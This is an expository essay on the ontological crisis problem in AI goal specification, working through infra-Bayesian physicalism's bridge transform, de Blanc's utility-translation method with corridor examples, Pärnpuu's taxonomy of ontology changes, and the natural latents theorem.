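The vocabulary of 1750 had the same problem with Earth and Twin Earth. The problem is worse if the agent can choose between the worlds. Filling the vault might take years of mining, while setting up the screen takes an afternoon, and a goal defined over percepts gives the agent no reason to mine.

A defender could reply that percepts are also evidence. Let *D*(*ν*) be the amount of diamond in the world according to the model *ν*, and define

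*u*\*(*h*) = Σ_*ν* *P*(*ν* | *h*) *D*(*ν*)

This is still a function of histories, and it gives a low score to an agent that remembers setting up the screen. But to calculate it, the designers need to know how much diamond there is according to every model, including models written in terms they have never heard of, so *D* now has the domain problem.

### Computations instead of percepts

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021) propose an agent whose goal concerns which computations the universe carries out. They argue, in part, that an agent which describes everything in terms of its percepts reasons badly about physics. For such an agent, "every pixel goes black" is a very simple event, so the hypothesis that a physical constant changes whenever this happens is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. The agent therefore has to take seriously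 the idea that throwing a towel over its camera would alter the laws of nature. A physicist would dismiss this idea because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in the universe.

Their agent's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside instead. Each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, Φ, which may contain arrangements of atoms, configurations of quantum fields, or anything else. Because Φ varies between hypotheses, the goal can't be a function of the physical state. Kosoy and Appel consider requiring every hypothesis to include a map from its own Φ to the ontology in which the designers stated the goal. They decide against it because the towel problem would return in another form. With such a map, it would take little extra complexity to add that the constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

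Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats value as a property of the computations that physical processes carry out. Γ is the set of all ways of assigning an output to every program. Since Γ doesn't mention physics, it can stay the same while Φ, the set of possible physical states, changes. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later revision of the theory, points out that all such agents have goals with the same domain, which makes it easy to say when two of them have the same goal. A reply in the comments under the 2021 post says the theory deals with ontological crises by simply asserting that computations are the correct ontology.

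### The bridge transform

The agent still has to find out which programs a given universe is running. Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the *bridge transform*, which works roughly as follows:

1. The input is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the physical state. It might include, for example, the belief that if a program outputs 1, a certain lamp is green.
2. For each combination of outputs and physical state that the belief allows, the transform considers which other outputs are compatible with the same physical state.
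3. It returns a belief about three things: the actual outputs, the physical state, and a set *α* containing all the assignments of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If every assignment in *α* gives a program the same output, the universe is running that program.
4. The agent then discards the physical state, and its goal is a *loss function* of the outputs and *α*. A loss is a score that the agent tries to make as low as possible.

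A belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected loss across the set. Without this, the test for whether the universe is running a program would be useless. An agent that is already certain of a program's output can't consider what the world would look like if the output were different, so under the theory's definition the universe always counts as running a program that computes 2 + 2.

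In a toy case, a single program outputs 1 if a particular eleven-digit number is prime and 0 if it isn't. The agent has no idea which it will output. The universe consists of one lamp, either green or red.

| Chance of green if the number is prime | Chance of green if it is not | Chance that the universe is running the program |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 30% | at least 50% |
| 60% | 60% | anything from 0% to 100% |

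In the top row, the lamp shows the answer. If the lamp is green, an output of 0 is incompatible with the physical state, so *α* contains only the assignment with output 1. In the bottom row, the lamp behaves the same way whatever the answer is, so nothing physical has to depend on the program. The middle row could describe a computer that works half of the time. When it works, the lamp shows the answer, and when it doesn't, the lamp comes on at random and is green 60% of the time. The chance of green is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the number is prime, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it isn't. The minimum chance that the program is running is the difference between these chances, 0.5. For universes with more than two states, Kosoy and Appel prove that this minimum is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

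None of these calculations depends on what lamps are made of. If the universe had regions of glint and murk instead, the agent would compare two distributions over those and get the same kind of answer. The designers also do not have to specify in advance which physical events correspond to which programs. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), Kosoy explains that the agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses about this correspondence and narrows them down as it gets evidence.

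"Running" has a very broad meaning here. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid counts as running 7 × 9. The number of times a universe runs a program makes no difference. Kosoy told Filan that this number is not well-defined, because there is no clear line between two servers running the same program side by side and one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

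### Why the agent can't want a program to stop

The table gives minimum chances but no maximum below 100%. The bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a program but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel want it to work this way because a physical description may always turn out to be a rough picture of something finer. For example, there may be a level beneath quantum fields where events encode people who are suffering. An agent that had ruled this out based on its old physics would have to retract that conclusion.

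Suppose a program simulates a person in agony, and the designers set the loss at 10 if the universe runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can smash the only computer it knows is running the program, but it can't rule out that the program is also running somewhere else. Because the agent judges each action by its worst case, its expected loss is 10 whether or not it smashes the computer, so it has no reason to do so.

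Kosoy and Appel therefore require loss functions to obey the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs can never increase the loss if the outputs of programs stay the same. Designers gain nothing by breaking this rule, because the agent will behave as if the loss in each situation were the highest loss in any situation where at least as much is running. In the example, this turns the 0 into a 10.

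For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never be bad. No universe can be worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel admit that this is odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest several explanations, including that humans are imperfect physicalists and that something is wrong with the theory. They also argue that the practical harm might be limited, because an AI with human preferences in this form would choose badly mainly when the alternative to destroying everything was even worse.

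The 2025 revision removes the restriction with a *conservative* bridge transform. It starts from those beliefs allowed by the original transform in which the universe is running as little as possible. For the bottom row of the table, it would give the result that the universe isn't running the program. Designers can then give the simulated agony a loss of 10 and get an agent that tries to prevent it.

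The new conservative transform has a defect that Kosoy and Appel had predicted in 2021 for a similar fix. When an agent narrows down its beliefs about mathematics and physics, it should have fewer possibilities to consider, but with this transform it can have new ones. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a program with two possible outputs in a universe with one physical state. An agent that knows nothing concludes that physics has no connection with the program. If it then becomes certain of the output, it concludes that the universe is running the program, a possibility it had previously excluded. The same can happen when an agent moves to a more detailed ontology, so the defect matters to anyone worried about unforeseen physics. Nobody has yet shown how well agents of either kind would learn.

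### Coverage and expressive power

Percepts and computations are available in so many contexts because defining them requires so few assumptions about the world. Hutter's main paper on AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, assumes only that a computable distribution generates the environment. But if a vocabulary leaves out every feature that some universe might lack, nobody can use it to state a goal that depends on such a feature.

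If a goal either is or isn't satisfied in each of eight contexts, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible goals. A goal defined on percepts must treat contexts with the same percepts alike, so if the agent's percepts sort the contexts into two groups, designers can state only 2² = 4 of those goals. If facts about computations sort the contexts into four groups, designers can use those facts to state 2⁴ = 16. Facts about computations always allow at least as many distinctions as percepts do, because the agent is itself a program, and whether the universe runs that program on a certain history is a fact about computations.

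The additional goals include many that people have. Kosoy gives the example of caring about the suffering of someone you can't see, which a percept goal can't express. If the person's mind is a computation, a loss function can refer to it directly.

A goal defined over computations can't refer to what is carrying them out. Filan describes a quantum world containing a simulation of a classical universe, and a classical world containing a simulation of a quantum one. If both worlds run the same programs, the agent has to value them equally. Kosoy accepts this, and says some people may find it liberating because we needn't worry about whether we live in a simulation. Filan also asks whether an agent could want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answers that in some sense it couldn't.

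That is a serious limitation for a context-dependent goal, because a goal function is supposed to return chairs in one kind of universe and sofas in another. Designers could try to replace "if physics is quantum" with "if the universe is running quantum mechanics". The monotonicity principle rules this out, because a universe that runs only classical chairs would have a low loss, and adding a quantum computation without any sofas would raise it. The conservative transform permits such a goal, but a classical universe would then count as quantum as soon as somebody in it simulated quantum mechanics.

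### Is diamond a computation?

Kosoy and Appel's clearest example of a goal about the world is having as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. A stretch of the grid's history counts as real if the universe runs the computations that produce each cell's state from earlier ones. The loss then depends on the gliders in the best stretch of history that is real. This goal has a value whatever the universe is made of, and the value seems to be the right one, because a glider is nothing more than a pattern.

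Kosoy and Appel suggest treating diamond in the same way. The designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, and a history described by that theory counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. The theory could be classical physics, with diamond defined by its visible and chemical properties, or quantum mechanics, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel say that these definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others, as in the Twin Earth story, and they regard the choice as a matter of definition. They leave open what to do if the theory involves chance.

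On Kosoy's account, a paperclip maximiser with this kind of goal wants the universe to run simulations of worlds that contain a lot of paperclips. A diamond maximiser would likewise be satisfied with simulated diamond and would not need to mine any. Because the loss depends only on the best history, one simulation of a universe packed with diamond would count for more than all the diamonds in the ground. This might be acceptable for a goal about minds, if a simulated person matters as much as any other, but simulated diamonds would be useless to someone who wanted diamonds for drill bits.

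Designers in 1900 would also have had to write their theory of indivisible atoms into the goal. A universe of quantum fields may never run that theory's equations, because nothing that happens there depends on the exact position they predict for each atom. The goal function would still be defined, but its value could be zero in a universe full of diamonds until someone ran the old equations on a computer. Kosoy and Appel allow the theory to be incomplete, so the designers could leave out details they were unsure of, but they would have to guess which ones. Otherwise, they would need a rule for deciding when an arrangement of quantum fields is close enough to a lattice of classical atoms. Such a rule maps the new physical ontology to the old one, and Kosoy and Appel were trying to avoid using such a map.

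## De Blanc's method for translating a utility function

In 2011 de Blanc had already proposed a way to find a map from a new ontology to an old one. He assumes that an agent's goal is a utility function, which gives a number to each state in the agent's ontology, and that the agent then adopts a better ontology. In one of his examples, an agent that uses classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can calculate the utility of a state from its atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear, so the goal may be undefined. He calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can make plans.

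### Finite state models

The method applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent's action goes in as a *motor symbol*, the model moves to a new state, and a *sensor symbol* comes out as the agent's percept. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, the sensor symbol depends only on the current state, and both can involve chance. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely:

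- For each action *x*, the transition matrix *Tˣ* has one row and one column per state. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that *x* takes the model from state *j* to state *i*.
- The output matrix *A* has one row per sensor symbol and one column per state. Each column gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols in that state.

A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one. Both models must use the same motor and sensor symbols.

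De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from left to right. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so *b* and *c* look the same to it. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which gives the four squares the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares, 1 to 5. Squares 2, 3 and 4 look the same to it.

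### The state map

The old utility function takes old states as input, so the agent needs a state map φ from new states to old ones. If φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state *j* counts as old state *i*, the utility of *j* is

*U*₁(*j*) = Σᵢ *U*₀(*i*) φᵢⱼ

This is the composed function *U*₀∘φ, the average old utility of the states that *j* might count as.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

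1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in their labels, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

His argument for the third condition is that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

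The first condition means that designers don't need words for the states of an ontology they did not foresee, because the matrices contain everything the method uses. In this respect, the hidden states are like the variables in a Ramsey sentence, and the motor and sensor symbols are like the old vocabulary that keeps the sentence from being empty.

### The criterion

To measure how far a map is from being an isomorphism, the method uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If *P* is the true probability distribution and *Q* is an approximation to it, the divergence is

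*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) log₂ (*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same. If something is certain to happen and *Q* gives it a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit. If *Q* gives it 1/8, the divergence is 3 bits, and if *Q* gives it zero, the divergence is infinite. The divergence between two matrices is the sum of the divergences between their corresponding columns.

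Isomorphisms are invertible, so the method also looks for a second map from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other, an idea that computer scientists call *bisimulation*. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model with φ, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The prediction should be close to what the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar percepts. The best pair of maps minimises

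Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹*A*₀φ and φ*A*₁φ⁻¹ in the output terms, but this must be a slip. In the corridor example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and *A*₀ has three rows, so they can't be multiplied. The version above follows the paper's prose. It leaves the sensor symbols untranslated, which makes sense because the models share them.

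A commenter in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asks why the paper uses this divergence, which changes if one swaps *P* and *Q*. The choice seems somewhat arbitrary, but the sum stays the same if one swaps the two models, since that only swaps φ and φ⁻¹.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. Ten runs found several local optima, and the best of them had this φ:

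| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the other direction, φ⁻¹ sends *a* to 1 and *d* to 5. It sends *b* to square 2 with probability 0.715 and to square 3 with probability 0.270, and it sends *c* to square 4 with probability 0.715 and to square 3 with probability 0.283. (What little remains goes to square 1.)

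With this map, the goal of standing at the right end gets the utilities (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent walks to square 5, as most people would expect. De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, one might want the agent to stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it thought. The output terms count against that reading, because square 4 looks like neither end and *d* always looks like the right end. A map that sent 4 entirely to *d* would make those terms infinite, and so would a map that reversed the corridor.

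If the goal is instead to stand on the second square from the left, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0), the translated utilities are (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The middle square is worth about half as much as the second.

The half arises because moving right and moving left from square 3 require different translations of that square. It doesn't represent uncertainty, since the agent may know exactly which square it is on and how the corridor works. When the agent moves right from square 3, it arrives at square 4. The old model gives this result if 3 counts as *b*, because moving right from *b* leads to *c*, which usually translates to 4. If 3 counts as *c*, the old model puts the agent at *d*, which translates to 5. When the agent moves left, 3 has to count as *c* for the agent to arrive at square 2. With this φ⁻¹, translating 3 entirely to either old square would make one of these moves impossible and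 the quantity that the search minimizes infinite. A different φ⁻¹ could keep that quantity finite, but the best pair of maps that the search found splits 3 about evenly.

The split affects what the agent does. The agent can't stand still except at an end, so under its old model the best it could do was step on and off *b*, which gave an average utility of 0.5 whether the other square was *a* or *c*. In the new model, alternating between 2 and 1 still averages 0.5, but alternating between 2 and 3 averages about 0.75, so the agent will spend half its time on the middle square. Designers who wanted it only on the second square would probably not have asked for that.

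The same half is appropriate for other goals. If the agent wanted to be as far right as possible, and the four squares had utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new squares would get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Whether averaging suits an in-between state depends on the goal, which the criterion does not take into account.

De Blanc says that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers it, which is true for the ends but not for the middle square. The middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time and as each of its neighbours about 36% of the time.

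It is also uncertain which map the search will return. A best pair of maps exists whenever the quantity being minimized is finite for at least one pair, but several pairs may be equally good, and hill-climbing may stop at a worse one. Two agents with the same code and different random starting points could therefore end up with different goals. Small errors of this kind matter because they are hard to notice. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of what can happen to a utility function in an ontological crisis. Armstrong rates a utility function with a lot of added noise as more dangerous than one scrambled in a way the agent can still influence, since people may detect the scrambling.

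### Translating the goal before the agent is switched on

The corridor agent translates its goal after discovering its mistake, but for practical use de Blanc proposes translating the goal before the agent is switched on. The agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies, which the programmer might specify concisely as a *parametric family*, a set of models that differ only in their parameter values. The programmer would write a utility function for one model that people can understand, and a program would translate it to every other model in the family. The agent would then have what he calls a "complete utility function".

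This is a goal function in the sense used so far. If θ stands for the parameters and φ_θ for the map from the model with those parameters to the original one, then

*f*(θ) = *U*₀∘φ_θ

The context is the model that θ picks out, the target is a scoring of that model's states, and the domain is the family of models. Designers can define a family without considering each member. "Corridors with any number of squares" is a family, and so is every finite state model with the given motor and sensor symbols. Fifty numbers are enough to specify any model with five states, two actions and three sensor symbols, so designers don't need to imagine what those states might be. If some finite state model describes a universe of quantum fields well enough, designers in 1900 could have included it in the family without having the concept of a quantum field.

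A complete utility function also lets the agent compare plans while it is unsure which model is right. Suppose the agent is standing at the left end and wants to be on the second square. It thinks there is a 60% chance of four squares and a 40% chance of five. Moving right once has an expected utility of 1, while moving right twice has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.503, or about 0.2.

Another advantage of translating everything directly from the original model is that the result doesn't depend on the order of the agent's discoveries. Suppose an agent instead translates its goal each time it changes its mind. It comes to believe there are five squares, then finds that there were four after all. Because the criterion treats the two models alike, φ⁻¹ translates the goal back. The goal of standing on *b* began as (0, 1, 0, 0) but ends up as roughly (0, 0.85, 0.14, 0), even though the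 agent is back to its original model.

The family must still contain the right model, or one close to it, and the translation to that model must be good. The criterion itself shows where that translation fails.

### States that can trade places

Suppose the old model has two states for a vault, *g* if it contains diamonds and *l* if it contains lead. The camera shows the same picture in both states, and nothing the agent can do changes the contents or reveals them. The designers want diamonds, so *g* has utility 1 and *l* has utility 0. The agent then gets a new model that is the same except that *g* is renamed 1 and *l* is renamed 2. One map sends 1 to *g* and 2 to *l*, and another does the opposite. Both maps are isomorphisms with a cost of zero, so they meet all three of de Blanc's conditions, even though the second reverses the goal by giving lead a utility of 1 and diamonds a utility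 of 0.

The same thing happens in any model with two states that have the same outputs and the same transitions, both into them and out of them. Let *P* be the matrix that swaps two old states, and suppose that the swap makes no difference to the old model, so that *P*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*P* = *T*₀ˣ for every action and *A*₀*P* = *A*₀. Now replace φ with *P*φ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹*P*⁻¹. The old model's predictions about the new one become

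φ⁻¹*P*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*P*φ = φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ and *A*₀*P*φ = *A*₀φ

so the first two parts of the criterion stay the same. The other two parts compare the same pairs of numbers as before in a different order. The swap therefore costs nothing, and the criterion gives no reason to carry over a goal that depends on the difference between the two states.

If the new model has only one state for the vault, the best-fitting map splits it equally between *g* and *l*. That state then has utility 0.5 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to care about the vault.

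Unlike a goal about percepts, de Blanc's utility function applies to hidden states. But his criterion distinguishes those states only by their outputs and the transitions into and out of them. If scratching the contents of the vault produced different sensor symbols for diamond and lead, the two states would no longer be interchangeable.

Other definitions of bisimulation avoid the problem by taking the goal into account. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) defines two states as bisimilar if they have the same expected reward and equivalent distributions over the next bisimilar states. The diamond state and the lead state would then count as different because their rewards differ. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend a distance based on this idea to states in any two models, and prove that it is symmetric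 and obeys a triangle inequality. Their distance can help an agent transfer a policy from one model to another. But a Markov decision process includes rewards, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis is still trying to find rewards for its new states.

Sometimes designers know that interchangeable states are equally good. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and gets a reward for pressing a button when it is on the button's square. There are sixteen possible arrangements of hand and button, but only three if one ignores rotations and reflections. A human evaluator watches from below, seeing only part of what happens, and gives feedback. Her feedback is enough to work out what she values if one assumes that she doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected, but not if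 one allows reward functions that treat mirror images differently. Adding a similar symmetry assumption to de Blanc's method would make some swaps harmless, but it would not help the designers of the vault, who care about the difference between the swapped states.

### Percepts that the old model ruled out

The criterion also fails if the agent observes something to which its old model gave a probability of zero. Suppose the sensor can register a blue light, the old model gives blue light a probability of zero on every square, and in the new model square 3 always glows blue. The row for blue light in *A*₀ is all zeros, so the same row in *A*₀φ is too, whatever φ is. The approximation therefore gives a probability of zero to something that is certain to happen on square 3, and the divergence is infinite. Since this is true of every map, the method cannot choose between them. The divergence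 is also infinite for every map if the new model never produces a symbol to which the old one gave a positive probability.

This is a serious problem, because a percept that the old model ruled out is one of the best reasons an agent could have to replace that model. The five-square corridor avoids the problem only because each symbol the agent perceives is possible under the old model. The old model rules out only the sequence, in which walking from one end to the other takes four moves instead of three.

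The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which replaces zeros with small positive numbers. Suppose we give blue light a probability of ε on each old square and scale down the other symbols to make room. The probability of blue light on square 3, as approximated by the old model, is then

(*A*₀φ)(blue, 3) = Σᵢ ε φᵢ₃ = ε

because the entries in each column of φ add up to 1. The cost of the blue light is log₂(1/ε), which is about 6.6 bits if ε is 1%. It is finite now, but it is the same for every map. Nor does the reverse comparison help if it keeps the original old outputs. Moving a little weight from any old square onto the glowing one costs the same amount, whichever old square it comes from.

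The agent can then still choose a map from how the squares connect, which in the corridor would be enough to place square 3 in the middle. But the new symbol doesn't help it choose. This would matter a great deal in Pärnpuu's example, where a program models English as strings of letters and then learns from texts with punctuation. "You know what this is" can be a statement or a question, and a reader can tell which from the question mark. A letters-only model gives the question mark a probability of zero. After smoothing, the mark has the same probability whether the program treats the sentence as a statement or as a question.

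Designers could smooth unevenly, for example by giving blue light a probability of 2% on *b* and 1% on *c*. The penalty for blue light would then be 1 bit smaller for a map that counted the glowing square as *b* than for one that counted it as *c*. But to choose those numbers, the designers would need an opinion about which old square a blue light suggests, and they had never expected to see a blue light.

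### Size, bodies and clocks

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says that it covers only a certain class of ontologies, and hopes to begin work on the subject rather than finish it. A commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thinks that looking for specific algorithms is doomed or at least highly premature, since changing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. That seems too harsh, because an explicit algorithm makes it possible to work out where it fails.

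The method is also intractable for large models. A model with 300 features that can each be present or absent has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰. A matrix with a column for each state would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any practical version would have to use the structure of the models instead of listing their states, and de Blanc leaves that work to others.

He also leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, continuous models, and models with time steps of different lengths. With new sensors, the output matrices of the old and new models no longer have matching rows, and with new motors, the transition matrices no longer have matching actions. If one step of the old model takes as long as two steps of the new one, an old transition matrix should be compared with the square of a new one, but the criterion compares single steps. All of these problems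 could easily arise together, since an agent that discovers new physics will probably have built new instruments to do it.

### Changes that are not changes of detail

A corridor with five squares instead of four is a more finely divided version of the same thing. Pärnpuu argues that such changes of *granularity* are only one kind of ontology change, and that researchers have treated several different problems as if they were one. He divides changes of granularity into three types, in order of difficulty:

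- In simple reduction, a *bridge law* connects a category in one model with a category in the other, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules.
- In multiple realisability, one category corresponds to many different ones at another level. For example, pain may involve different brain states in different people.
- In incommensurability, the concepts of the two theories have no logical relation, and only the observations connect them. Pärnpuu follows Paul Feyerabend in putting the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's here.

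Pärnpuu thinks that bridge laws fail in the second type, but a state map works well there. Each new state has its own column in φ, so a hundred brain states can all count as pain. A state map exists even in the third type, because the method requires only shared actions and percepts. Pärnpuu holds that an agent would have to understand both theories to make such a change safely. The map that best predicts the agent's percepts could fail to preserve what the agent's designers valued in the old theory.

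His other main category is a change of *context*, where the level of detail stays the same. In his adapted corridor example, the agent still moves only left and right, but it now sees a grid with four rows of four squares. Then the top row gets a fifth square while the agent is in the second row, so the agent can no longer reach the rightmost square in its world. Pärnpuu says it is not obvious what would happen. If the agent's sensor still reports a right end whenever the agent reaches the end of a row, a map that gets the outputs exactly right must count the end of every row as *d*. The agent would then stop at the end of its own row. But if the designers had meant the rightmost square in the whole grid, the method could not have learned this from the old corridor.

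In a more realistic case, an agent drives people to work to raise economic growth. It then learns astrophysics, and one car journey now seems negligible on the scale of the universe. Pärnpuu thinks this agent should ignore the wider context, whereas the language program should make use of punctuation. A state map can easily ignore distant galaxies by sending new states that differ only in those galaxies to the same old state.

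Pärnpuu suggests that an agent deciding whether to use or ignore a wider context simulate both models and keep the one in which it succeeds more often. This might work if there is an independent measure of success, such as how closely the program's sentences resemble human ones. Without one, the method seems likely to lead to wishful thinking, because the agent would choose its beliefs about the world according to how well it would do if they were true.

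Social context is even less like anything in the corridor. A machine that looks after human health might define a human being by biological criteria, and then encounter patients with artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. People once used "person" in a way that excluded slaves. According to Pärnpuu, an agent has to study how people talk and behave to follow such changes. It would not learn who counts as a person from a better model of physics.

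He also describes *warrantless goals*, which rest on a mistake about the world. Someone in the Middle Ages who believed that witches caused disease might have built a machine to get rid of witches. The sensible translation into a modern ontology is that there are no witches, but de Blanc's criterion can't produce it. If no new state corresponded even partly to the old state in which a witch is at large, that state's row in φ would be all zeros, and the new model would give zero probability to every transition into it. In the old model, a witch at large today may still be at large tomorrow, so the divergence would be infinite. Any map with a finite divergence must therefore treat something in the new model as at least partly a witch at large, and the machine would try to get rid of it.

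## Conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist

De Blanc's criterion returns the best map it can find between two models, even if that map is bad. Before switching an agent on, designers would like to know whether a good translation will exist, including into models nobody has thought of yet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that identifies which concepts must have a counterpart in every other model that meets a few conditions.

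### Two agents and two observables

The theorem is about latent variables. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, and both models include two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, usually representing two parts of the world some distance apart in space or time. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains them with Λ_B. Alice might use temperature where Bob uses a long list of molecular velocities.

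The models must meet two conditions:

- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may disagree about everything else.
- **Mediation:** Each latent explains the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. For someone who already knows the latent's value, learning *X*₁ is no help in predicting *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

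A die's unknown bias mediates between its rolls, because one roll helps predict the next only by providing evidence about the bias.

A latent is *redundant* if we can work out its value from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it if each patch shows some of the paint. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it both mediates and is redundant. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help us predict the state of a distant chunk.

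### The theorem and its proof

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, as long as the two conditions hold. According to the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

To prove the "if" part, suppose that Λ_A = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), and fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's.

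The "only if" part holds because Bob may use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. Each meets the mediation condition trivially, since it can't vary once we know it. A translation is guaranteed for both choices only if Alice's latent is a function of *X*₁ alone and also a function of *X*₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. Alice's latent mediates by assumption, so it is then natural.

It follows that if both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and they differ only in their labels.

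Neither half of the proof requires Alice's latent to mediate, so a goal only needs to be redundant. A target is guaranteed to survive every qualifying change of model if and only if one can determine it from either part of the world alone. This helps designers because very few of the things people want explain everything that two parts of the world have in common.

### A case with three bits

Let *B*, *N*₁ and *N*₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let *X*₁ = (*B*, *N*₁) and *X*₂ = (*B*, *N*₂). We can think of the observables as photographs of one lamp from two cameras. *B* is whether the lamp is on, *N*₁ is whether there is a speck of dust on the first lens, and *N*₂ is the same for the second lens. Here are some latents that Bob might try:

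| Bob's latent | Does it mediate? | Does it fix *B*? | Does it fix *N*₁? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | yes | yes | no |
| *B* and *N*₂ | yes | yes | no |
| *B* and *N*₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| *N*₁, and whether *B* equals *N*₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| *N*₁ | no | no | yes |

The last row doesn't qualify, because even when we know about the dust, we still need the lamp to explain why the photographs match. In all the other rows, Bob's latent determines *B*, so a goal of keeping the lamp on has a value in each of his models. This is true even in the fourth row, where no single part of Bob's model represents the lamp. He stores only the dust and whether the lamp matches it, but we can work out from these whether the lamp is on.

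A goal of keeping the first lens dusty is not guaranteed to have a translation. Alice may use *B* and *N*₁ as her latent, but Bob can make all the same predictions using *B* alone, and every state of his latent leaves the dust as a fifty-fifty chance. Designers could instead define this goal by the photograph itself, which shows the dust, but they could not do that for something hidden. Suppose a bit *H* records whether a sealed vault contains diamonds or lead, and neither photograph gives any clue to it. Alice's latent may include *H*, but Bob can drop it without changing any prediction. De Blanc's criterion could not distinguish the two vault states either, but the theorem at least lets designers see in advance that a goal about the vault may not translate.

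### Small errors

Real cases of redundancy are nearly always approximate. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error, ε_red, by how many bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after one has seen a single observable. They measure the mediation error, ε_med, with the same divergence that de Blanc uses. With two observables, a latent that approximately mediates then fixes a redundant variable to within

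ε_med + 2ε_red

bits.

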